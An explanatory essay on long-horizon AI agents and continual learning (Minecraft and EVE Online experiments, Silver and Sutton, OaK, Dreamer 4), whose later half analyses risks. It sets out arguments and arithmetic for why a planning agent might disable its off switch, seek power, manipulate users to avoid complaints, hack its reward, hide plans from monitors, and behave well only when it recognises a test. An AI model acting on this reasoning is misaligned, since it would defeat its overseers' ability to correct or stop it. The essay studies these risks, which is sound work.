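The SIMA Team says that SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether it has reached its goal. These are the tasks where combining long-horizon strategy with broad knowledge should matter most. Newer Gemini models have completed a much longer task, but without playing from the screen.

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon in a new Minecraft world. Before the fight, a player has to complete about a dozen steps in order, from gathering wood and iron to finding an underground portal. The agents had no special training for the game. They wrote short programs to control their characters, read the results as text, and kept shared notes on what they learned. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having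 written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The run cost about $520 at list prices.

The agents' weights stayed fixed, so everything they learned during the run was in their notes, their saved programs or their context. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a fault in the crafting commands. A piece of code that corrected it later appeared in 655 programs across all four agents.

The agents did not always use what they knew. Crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon, and game guides commonly advise destroying them first. The agents opened the portal after about 13 hours but recognised the problem only after about 21 hours, by which time the dragon had killed them repeatedly. Once one agent pointed it out, the team destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. CivBench's agents had a similar weakness.

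This was a single run on Easy difficulty. The software also gave the agents exact information about their surroundings, including blocks hidden behind rock, and planned their walking routes. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels, as SIMA 2 does, "remains much harder". They also say the run does not test whether the agents could play a game they had never seen, because Gemini already knew a lot about Minecraft. Even so, an agent that can write programs seems able to pursue a goal for a day without a tree search or any training in the game. Much of SIMA 2's difficulty with long tasks may therefore come from its short memory, its smaller model and the demands of controlling a character in real time.

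### The EVE Online programme

DeepMind's next test involves much longer periods. In May 2026 it announced a research partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind the space game EVE Online. Thousands of people share the game's single universe, which has run continuously since 2003. They trade across thousands of star systems, form alliances and fight wars, and their decisions can have consequences for years. Google also bought a minority stake in the studio, according to Ashurst, a law firm that advised on the deal.

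Moufarek and Bolton list four abilities that DeepMind wants to study:

- continual learning in a constantly changing world;
- memory that lasts far longer than a model's context;
- planning over weeks, months or even years;
- cooperation, competition and negotiation among many players.

Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* reports that Bolton named long-term planning and continual learning as skills AI has not yet fully mastered.

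The research will begin with an offline copy of the game, which runs on a local server and does not affect the live game, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. DeepMind then plans to study how people and agents behave together in EVE Frontier, a related game whose players can program parts of the world. Because the rules there can change, an agent can't rely on what it learned earlier. DeepMind says it would consider bringing agents into the main game only once their abilities are mature.

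The offline copy is safer for players, but it removes much of what makes EVE difficult. Human players create the game's markets, alliances and betrayals, and the copy has only whatever the researchers put in their place. It can still test memory and continual learning if the agents stay in one world for a long time. Agents could also play faster than people or restart from a saved position, which would make training easier but make the test more like the repeated games that AlphaZero learned from. DeepMind does not appear to have published any results from the programme yet.

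## Silver and Sutton: learning from experience instead of human text

An agent in EVE Online would have to keep learning in a world that never restarts. David Silver and Richard Sutton want future AI systems to gain most of their knowledge from this kind of ongoing experience, using human text at most as a starting point. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and Silver is one of his former students.

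Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a system can match people in many areas by imitating them, but can't learn a theorem or a technology that nobody has discovered yet that way. They also expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, and the data improves as the agent does.

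Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into periods. Reinforcement learning first mastered games and simulations but couldn't extend to open-ended problems without a precise reward. Language models then handled a broader range of tasks but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect the next period to combine the two, so they treat human data as a stage rather than rejecting it outright. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more. Because of its pretraining, AlphaProof is a better example of a joint system than of learning without human data.

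In April 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from imitation alone was slowing. Language models have improved quickly since then, but much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't clearly contradict their claim.

### What Silver and Sutton would change

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would learn from one long stream of experience instead of from separate conversations. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and activity for months and give advice that has no immediate benefit but improves their health later. Agents would also act on the world directly, for example by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.

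Rewards would come from the consequences of these actions. When developers train a language model on human preferences, people usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton would reward a cake recipe based on whether people enjoyed the cake, rather than whether an expert thought the recipe looked good.

Silver and Sutton would also let agents find their own ways of reasoning. They point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and that people got beyond such ideas only by testing them against the world. Their agents would use a world model to predict the results of each action, such as how a user's heart rate would change after joining a gym, and would correct the model whenever it was wrong. A language model could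 still help with this planning by choosing actions or simulating their results.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton gives a more general reason for learning during use, which he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be approximate, and the most useful approximation depends on the agent's situation. A traveller who can carry only one map is better off with a detailed map of the current city than a rough map of the world, but needs a new map in the next city.

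For the same reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Any program that generates such data describes a much smaller world than the real one, and people have to decide which data would be useful. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Developers would need echolocation experts to create the right training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not depend on them.

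The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it. He wants agents to build their own simulators from experience, so they can make these corrections themselves.

The hypothesis is a good argument for continual learning, but it doesn't show that the learning must change the model's weights rather than its context or written notes. Javed's best counterexample to the idea that context or notes are enough is people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they can learn to over two or three years by watching their feet, and it is hard to imagine anyone learning this from notes.

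### OaK, step by step

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that learns from experience. An option is a policy and a stopping condition, such as walking to the door and stopping on arrival. According to galtay's notes on the design, the knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following each option to its end.

In the abstract of a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton lists five steps by which the agent forms new abstractions. A household robot learning to make tea might go through them like this:

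1. It creates a new feature, a signal that tells it whether the kettle is full.
2. It sets itself the subtask of getting the kettle full.
3. By trial and error, it learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation after the option ends.
5. It plans with this model, treating "fill the kettle" as a single action.

Planning with options could make long tasks much easier. Suppose making tea takes 10,000 small movements, and the robot has 20 options that each cover 500 of them. Its plan then needs 20 steps instead of 10,000. If each prediction is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all 20 predictions will be right 82 per cent of the time, while a chain of 10,000 would almost certainly contain a mistake. The real advantage would be smaller, because the result of 500 movements is harder to predict than the result of one.

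Hierarchical agents such as SAGA also divide long tasks into parts, but their designers choose the parts. In OaK, the agent has to find them itself while it runs. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), Sutton told an audience there that the world is "too big" for an agent to represent in full, so the agent must keep forming new abstractions as it goes.

MuZero learns a model and plans with it, although Sutton told Sequoia that no system yet does this. Javed more accurately says that no system does it with abstractions it discovered for itself. OaK is still a proposal for how to build such a system. Sutton and his colleagues have published work on parts of OaK, but apparently not a complete agent that goes through all five steps in a complex world.

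### Learning rates and continual backpropagation

Every part of OaK has to keep learning without losing what it already knows. In ordinary training, the developers choose one step size, α, which controls how far each example moves the weights. In the simplest kind of network, the update is

new weight = old weight + α × error × input

OaK gives each weight its own step size, α, and adjusts it during learning. IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, raises a weight's α when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction, and lowers it when the corrections cancel out. A weight on a useful signal then adjusts quickly, while one on noise hardly moves. Sutton expects most weights in a large network to end up with tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes only the few weights it should.

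Small step sizes don't prevent another problem, called loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell apart two kinds of object in small ImageNet photographs. Each task had 600 training images and 100 test images of each kind. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy fell from about 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler linear model.

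Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how to change each weight. It starts from random weights, and their variety gives the network many possible features to build on. Over time this variety runs out, and some units stop contributing. Continual backpropagation restores it by replacing a few little-used units with new ones. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running average of

usefulness = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

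The algorithm occasionally replaces a unit with a low usefulness score. The new unit receives random incoming weights but outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's answers. Its usefulness score is therefore also zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. In one of the team's networks, a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update lost about one unit every 200 updates.

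With this change, the network continued to learn new image tasks well. This is strong evidence that, at least in small networks, ordinary training can reduce a network's ability to learn and fresh units can prevent that loss. The team measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it retained of earlier ones, so the result isn't evidence that the change cures catastrophic forgetting.

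Sutton nevertheless calls forgetting "totally curable". He expects the cure to come from combining individual step sizes with continual backpropagation, which he and Javed hope to do well within the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could simply apply the new algorithms to an existing language model. The network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so he would train a new model from scratch.

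### Two companies and their results so far

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company has raised $1.1 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company is worth $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing.

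Silver wants to build what he calls a "superlearner". *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote on behalf of Sequoia, an investor in the company, describes it as a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. This goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which accepted AlphaProof's use of human proofs as a starting point. The company plans to have agents learn in simulations, but it doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

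Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. Their first research post describes NetworkIDBD, an extension of IDBD to neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in a noisy stream of data, while the standard training method, which can't separate signal from noise, did much worse. These are the lab's own tests of one component, and they don't show that an agent built on it can plan.

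Oak Lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible today, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton calculates that if hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years. An agent that needs 2,000 watts now would then need about 20, though nobody has yet built the 2,000-watt agent.

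The two companies differ on simulation. Sutton says any simulation of the world is "microscopic", and Oak Lab wants agents to learn models of the world from their own experience. Ineffable's simulations would have to be rich enough to produce abilities that work outside them.

They also seem to differ on pretraining. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed does not object to pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Javed counts the code editor Cursor as an existing example of continual learning because it updates its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour. He objects that Cursor combines data from thousands of people, so no single user can teach their own copy something specific.

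### The case for starting from human knowledge

An agent that starts without prior knowledge may never find its first reward. Suppose it has ten possible actions at each step and receives a reward only after choosing the right one 12 times in a row. Random choices would succeed on average once in a trillion attempts, or about once every 32,000 years at one attempt per second. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, but an agent alone in an open world has no opponent.

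If the agent in the example received a reward for each correct choice and remembered that choice, it would need only about 120 tries in all. DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings, received similar rewards for each of 12 milestones, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Its designers also simplified the crafting controls. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn without human examples in a fairly open world, although people who knew the game chose the milestones.

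Human knowledge would enter through the simulators too. Engineers write the physics of a simulated world and decide what it contains, while generated worlds, such as those of Genie 3, come from a model trained on existing data. Even if an agent trained in such a world has never read any text, the world itself reflects what people knew or recorded, including their mistakes.

Experience in the real world is also slow, and no company can test a million one-year business plans. Text records what happened when other people tried similar plans. The record is incomplete and sometimes wrong, but learning from it is much faster than repeating the experience. Language would help with OaK's first step too, because words such as "kettle" and "contract" already name features that people have found useful for planning.

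Sutton usually replies by pointing to animals. Squirrels don't go to school, yet they solve difficult problems of movement and can get into almost any bird feeder. Even at school, he says, nobody can tell a child which muscles to move to pronounce "Paris". This is a good argument that imitation can't supply every skill, but a weaker one for starting from nothing, because a squirrel is born with a brain shaped by evolution. When Alfred Lin of Sequoia pointed out that school lets people learn 10,000 years of knowledge quickly, Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture as part of their experience.

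### Dreamer 4: practice inside recorded experience

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap of Google DeepMind presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), falls between imitation and learning from scratch. The team trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' key presses and mouse movements, to predict the next images from the agent's actions. The agent first learned to imitate the players and to recognise progress toward a goal. It then practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from human behaviour, similar to the one used to train Cicero.

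The agent never practised in the real game. When the team tested it there, it obtained diamonds in only about 0.7 per cent of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions from the start of a new world. The same agent did worse without the practice in its world model. The team could therefore build a usable simulator from human recordings, and reinforcement learning inside it improved on the players' example.

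The team also found that the world model needed only about 100 hours of recordings that included the players' actions to learn most of what actions do, and could learn the rest from video alone. This matters outside games because there is far more video of people doing things than records of their exact movements.

Dreamer 4 doesn't satisfy Sutton's requirements, because its world model stops learning once training ends. The agent also can't learn about anything missing from the recordings. If no player had ever entered a cave, the model would have to guess what caves contain, and the agent would practise in caves unlike the real ones. An obvious next step would be to let the agent play the real game and correct its model there, which would combine a start from human recordings with the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton want.

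### Rewards that users can correct

An agent that learns from consequences needs a reward that reflects what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to calculate this reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If it gives too much weight to steps, the agent might urge an injured user to keep walking. When the user complains, the network learns to give steps less weight. The agent maximises the current reward, while a second process adjusts that reward to make the user more satisfied.

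Silver and Sutton apply the idea of an adjustable reward to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They argue that signs of human concern could change the system's goal before this happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" in either case. They also warn that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that reason in non-human ways may be harder to understand.

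Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents more like MuZero than language models. He strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. A capable planner will look for any way to get its reward. If its reward depends on user feedback, it could satisfy the user by giving good advice, but also by hiding harm or manipulating the user's opinion.

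Silver and Sutton make this objection harder to answer by noting that human feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, with the other signals only serving it. A complaint then lowers the agent's score, and the agent can protect its score as well by preventing the complaint as by preventing the harm. Correcting the agent by trial and error assumes that users will notice a problem and be free to report it, which is reasonable for a fitness assistant but not for an agent that can predict the complaint months in advance.

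Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that developers can give a language model instructions in ordinary language, but must write a reinforcement learning agent's reward function in code, which is much more likely to leave out something important. This applies less directly to Silver and Sutton's reward network, which could take a user's words into account. But a trained network can also score actions wrongly, as DeepSeek found when longer training against a learned scorer led to reward hacking. Byrnes adds that an agent may learn a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Open-ended learning makes this harder to catch, because the agent keeps changing after its developers test it.

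Silver and Sutton don't appear to have answered Byrnes in print. They could reply that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, since an agent that cheats on its tasks never learns to do them. This gives companies a commercial reason to fix the cheating they can detect, but much less reason to fix an agent that does its tasks well and has learned to avoid complaints, because that agent looks like a success.

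*Welcome to the Era of Experience* contains another partial answer. Silver and Sutton expect AI self-improvement to slow down because real experience takes time to gather. Even a drug designed by AI, for example, still needs lengthy trials. The delay would give people more time to notice a badly chosen reward. But it applies only to learning in the real world, and Silver's company plans to train its agents in simulations, which can run much faster.

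## Why planning and broad knowledge may be more dangerous together

Byrnes's warning that a capable planner will look for any way to get its reward applies to AlphaGo too, but AlphaGo can search only among moves in Go, which involve no people, money or off switch. Cicero's broken promises likewise did no harm outside the game. A language model has learned a great deal about people, money and off switches, but predicting text about them doesn't require it to pursue any goal.

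A system with both abilities could find plans that run through the real world, including plans to keep itself running or to gain resources. The argument that this is dangerous has five steps:

1. The system chooses its actions by their long-term effect on some goal.
2. For many goals, it would help to stay switched on and to have more money, computing power or influence.
3. The system knows enough about the world to recognise this and to work out how.
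4. Nothing else it values, such as the welfare of the people affected, outweighs the gain.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The second step is partly mathematical. It is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. The other four steps are empirical claims about which systems companies will build and how they will use them, and any of these claims could prove false. For example, AlphaGo lacks the necessary knowledge, and a chatbot that only answers questions may have no long-term goal.

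### A detour that takes ten steps

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step. It could instead earn nothing for 10 steps while it acquires a resource, and then earn 2 per step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. The totals are

without the detour: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

with the detour: 2 × γ^10 / (1 − γ)

The detour is worth taking only if γ^10 is more than 0.5, which means γ must be above 0.933. This corresponds to an effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), of more than about 15 steps. The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent.

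| γ | Effective horizon | Total without the detour | Total with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 10 | 7.0 |
| 0.933 | 15 steps | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 20 | 23.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 180.9 |

These totals assume that the agent knows about the resource and is sure of getting it. If it instead gives the plan a probability q of working, and goes back to earning 1 per step if the plan fails, the detour has the higher expected total when γ^10 × (1 + q) is more than 1. The plan then needs an 11 per cent chance of success with γ at 0.99, and a 67 per cent chance with γ at 0.95.

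An agent without knowledge of the resource has no reason to give the plan even an 11 per cent chance, and it is very unlikely to find the right ten steps by accident. A language model may be able to get both the plan and a fair estimate of its chances from text. An agent with this knowledge can find the detour, and a long planning horizon makes it worth taking.

The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, but after each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off. With γ at 0.99, its expected total is about 50, and disabling the switch would raise this to 100. The agent would come out ahead even if disabling the switch took up to 34 steps without reward. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 9.2 and 10, and giving up even one step of reward to disable the switch would lower the agent's expected total. The agent needs only a long enough horizon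 and some knowledge of the switch to have a reason to disable it, even without a survival instinct.

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses no explicit discount. With GRPO, the horizon is the length of the task. The detour gains nothing in a 20-step task, but it raises the total reward from 100 to 180 in a 100-step task. Training on longer tasks therefore makes more detours of this kind worthwhile.

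### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more detailed version of the argument. He limits it to systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
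- **Strategic awareness:** that model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this knowledge when it plans. He counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as planners, but AlphaGo has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to promote an objective it is pursuing.

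Current agents are much closer to Carlsmith's description than GPT-3, his example of a language model. The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft made plans and carried them out for 27 hours, and any leading model can discuss off switches at length. It is less clear how often such models use this knowledge when they plan for other purposes.

Carlsmith's conditions cover many kinds of joint system. A planner can consist of several parts that don't plan individually, so splitting an agent into modules doesn't exempt it. The conditions also don't require learning during use, so a frozen model could qualify.

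His full argument has six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. The fifth is that in some cases this will go on until humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

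In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He gave the first premise 65 per cent, so his original estimate implies that, if the first is true, the other five together have about an 8 per cent chance. He describes these figures as subjective and highly unstable. They are most useful for showing where people disagree, since a reader can accept the first two premises and still reject the third.

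The incentives to build planning systems are uncertain too. Carlsmith points out that many valuable tasks, such as translation, may not need planning or strategic awareness, and that the danger itself might lead companies to build other kinds of system. But planning is useful, and training a planner may be the most efficient way to get good performance. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) calls agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. It attributes both the benefit and the risk to agency, because solving a problem involves choosing and starting one's own sub-goals. Meta and Google DeepMind combined planning with language models because each made the other more useful, which supports the case for strong incentives.

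Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because the damage could continue even as people try to repair it. A planner whose goal conflicts with theirs might work against them, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is only hard to clean up.

### What the power theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. They then define the power of a state s by how well the best possible agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

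power of s = (1 − γ) / γ × average of (best discounted total from s − reward at s)

The factor at the front converts the total reward into a typical reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. If the agent can choose among k states to stay in permanently, its power is k / (k + 1). A switched-off agent has only one such state, so its power is 1/2, while an agent with three has a power of 3/4.

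The main theorem is about what most reward functions favour. If an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is "off", there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to them. The off state gets the highest reward in 6, and the best policy avoids it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that in a case like this, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters. In Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

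The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy and can see the complete state of the world.
- It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a γ of 1.
- The larger set of outcomes contains a matching copy of the smaller one.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The last assumption matters most for real systems, because developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect it may still be hard to write a reward function that avoids the problem. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering parcels can earn more reward by preventing people from switching it off, because it can't deliver parcels while it's off.

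Even an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but north-east is the better choice for two-thirds of reward functions. The paper also doesn't establish when one agent's gain in power would leave others with less. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

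One of the paper's appendices gives an example that is directly relevant to combining planning with knowledge. An agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two final states, or right, where there are three. But two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of an extremely large number. Going left gives more usable power to an agent that hasn't discovered those actions, while going right gives more to one that knows them. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect an average reward of 1/2. One that knows how to reach the three easy states can expect 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five can expect 5/6. A limited agent therefore gains power by learning about its world, and pretraining on text provides a great deal of such learning.

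### Whether useful means pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help achieve the agent's goals. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but few people want that much power even in their imagination.

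In the ten-step example, an agent with γ at 0.99 gains about 81 from the detour. If the detour harmed someone and the agent counted the harm as a loss of 100, it would decline. But with γ at 0.999, the gain is 980, and the agent would take the detour despite the harm. Thorstad discusses this possibility under the name "rapid swamping" and says that nobody has given a good reason to expect it. An agent could also treat some harms as forbidden however large the gain, as many people do, so the disagreement is about which kind of agent training will produce.

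*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that instrumental convergence contains an important truth but is likely to predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, people's ordinary decisions about money may be poor evidence for or against power-seeking in artificial agents, since hardly anyone has had a chance at that much power.

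Thorstad accepts that training often produces goals slightly different from the intended ones. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But these systems were very simple, and Thorstad argues that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to misunderstand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

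Pretraining may thus teach a model human norms along with facts, which would give a joint system an advantage over a MuZero-style agent that learns only from reward. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of this, though, because a model could give the right answer to a moral question and still not act on it after a thousand steps toward a reward. Pretraining text also contains detailed accounts of fraud, blackmail and coups, so a model learns how people justify such acts as well as how they condemn them.

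Later training could also weaken the norms. SIMA 2 lost ability in mathematics and science, but we can't tell from this whether a model would lose its moral restraint in the same way. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the same tempting choices before and after long reinforcement learning. The choices would have to arise during real tasks rather than be posed as questions about ethics.

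### How well trained systems plan

Real agents fall far short of the optimal policies in the theorem. CivBench's agents abandoned many of their own plans, and the models tested on Freeciv positions chose wrongly in most of the scoreboard traps. The ten-step detour also requires accepting a lower score now to reach a better position later, so such a model would often miss it.

This is good evidence about the models tested, but it is less reassuring about later ones. The small model that learned from replayed Freeciv games avoided most of the traps, so training can correct the weakness. An agent also doesn't have to be optimal to notice an easy way to gain something. Developers will keep trying to make agents better at long tasks, and it may be hard to improve an agent's planning for a business without improving its planning for everything else.

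Another reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning strengthens what an agent has tried. An agent that never disabled an off switch in training was never rewarded for doing so. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could have learned only from moves it made or simulated. But a language model that reasons in writing can put together a plan it has never carried out, which is one of the main benefits of combining it with reinforcement learning.

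### Reading the plan

A language-model agent often writes down what it intends to do, so an overseer could notice a plan to avoid shutdown and intervene. An overseer couldn't do this with AlphaZero, because its plans are represented as numbers that nobody can read. This is a reason to think that adding language might make a planner safer.

How much it helps to read an agent's written reasoning depends on whether the text matches its behaviour. In CivBench, agents dropped plans they had written, which shows that a written plan can be a poor guide to an agent's next actions even when the agent has nothing to hide. The reasoning may also be hard for people to read. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games in its own shorthand, and Silver and Sutton want future agents to discover non-human ways of reasoning. If developers punish a model for writing down bad plans, it might learn to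 stop making them, or it might keep making them without writing them down.

The individual steps of a harmful plan can look harmless. An agent might request more computing power because its assigned task requires it or because the agent is trying to become harder to switch off. An overseer would have to judge the purpose of the request, which the agent may not have written down.

### Why safety tests might fail

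Companies rarely give a new system control of anything important without a trial, and banks, courts and regulators check what it does afterwards. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that existing ideas, including the economic theory of how to manage someone who acts on another's behalf, can deal with many of the problems AI agents raise. Carlsmith also expects most AI systems to be of other kinds, some of which may help keep the dangerous ones in check. These safeguards should work well against an agent that makes visible mistakes.

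They would work less well against an agent that behaves differently when it knows someone is watching. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in Science by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), is about "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would fit this definition. If developers have such an agent maximise its reward and at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop.

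In a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, the article's first author, explained when he would expect an agent to act on that incentive. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, and seek information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not rule out in advance that it could get more reward by interfering with how it receives reward, and the downsides of experimenting with this must not be too great. If the agent could also take control, Cohen thinks it probably would, and would then keep removing threats to its reward because the chance of an interruption never falls to zero.

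Cohen's argument depends on the agent pursuing reward for its own sake. Training doesn't guarantee that because, as Byrnes pointed out, an agent may learn a different goal that happened to match the reward during training. Whether large-scale training produces the kind of agent Cohen describes is an empirical question.

Cohen's argument about testing assumes only that the agent has some goal its developers would reject. They can't safely give it a real opportunity to seize control to see whether it would, because it might succeed. They can give it a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until they deploy it. Cohen warns that researchers might publish hundreds of papers in which the fake opportunity works, all on agents that can't recognise it, and learn nothing about the first agent that can. For the same reason, *A Review of the Evidence for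 Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's list the precondition that the system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment.

An agent that pretends to be safe gives up what it could gain now for something it expects after deployment. An agent that considers only the present task would have no reason to do this, so tests on it could still be informative even if it knew it was being tested. How quickly tests lose their value depends on how far ahead agents plan and how well they recognise tests. Researchers can measure both while the agents are still too weak to take control.

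### The proposed ban

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls. It wouldn't apply to weaker planners, and Cohen says governments should relax it once researchers know how to make the stronger ones safe. He accepts that some long-term planning agents could greatly benefit humanity, but says nobody yet knows how to identify or build those agents.

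To enforce a ban, regulators would have to identify a dangerous system before it was built. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities that an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the computing power and type of training needed to produce them. Systems trained with less computing power would be exempt. He would also exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects even a very good imitation to be only about as capable as a person. He admits that the rule would also block some harmless systems.

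Limits on training compute are poorly suited to systems that combine planning with broad knowledge, because computation after the main training can greatly increase a system's ability, as it did with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) raises this problem and proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own.

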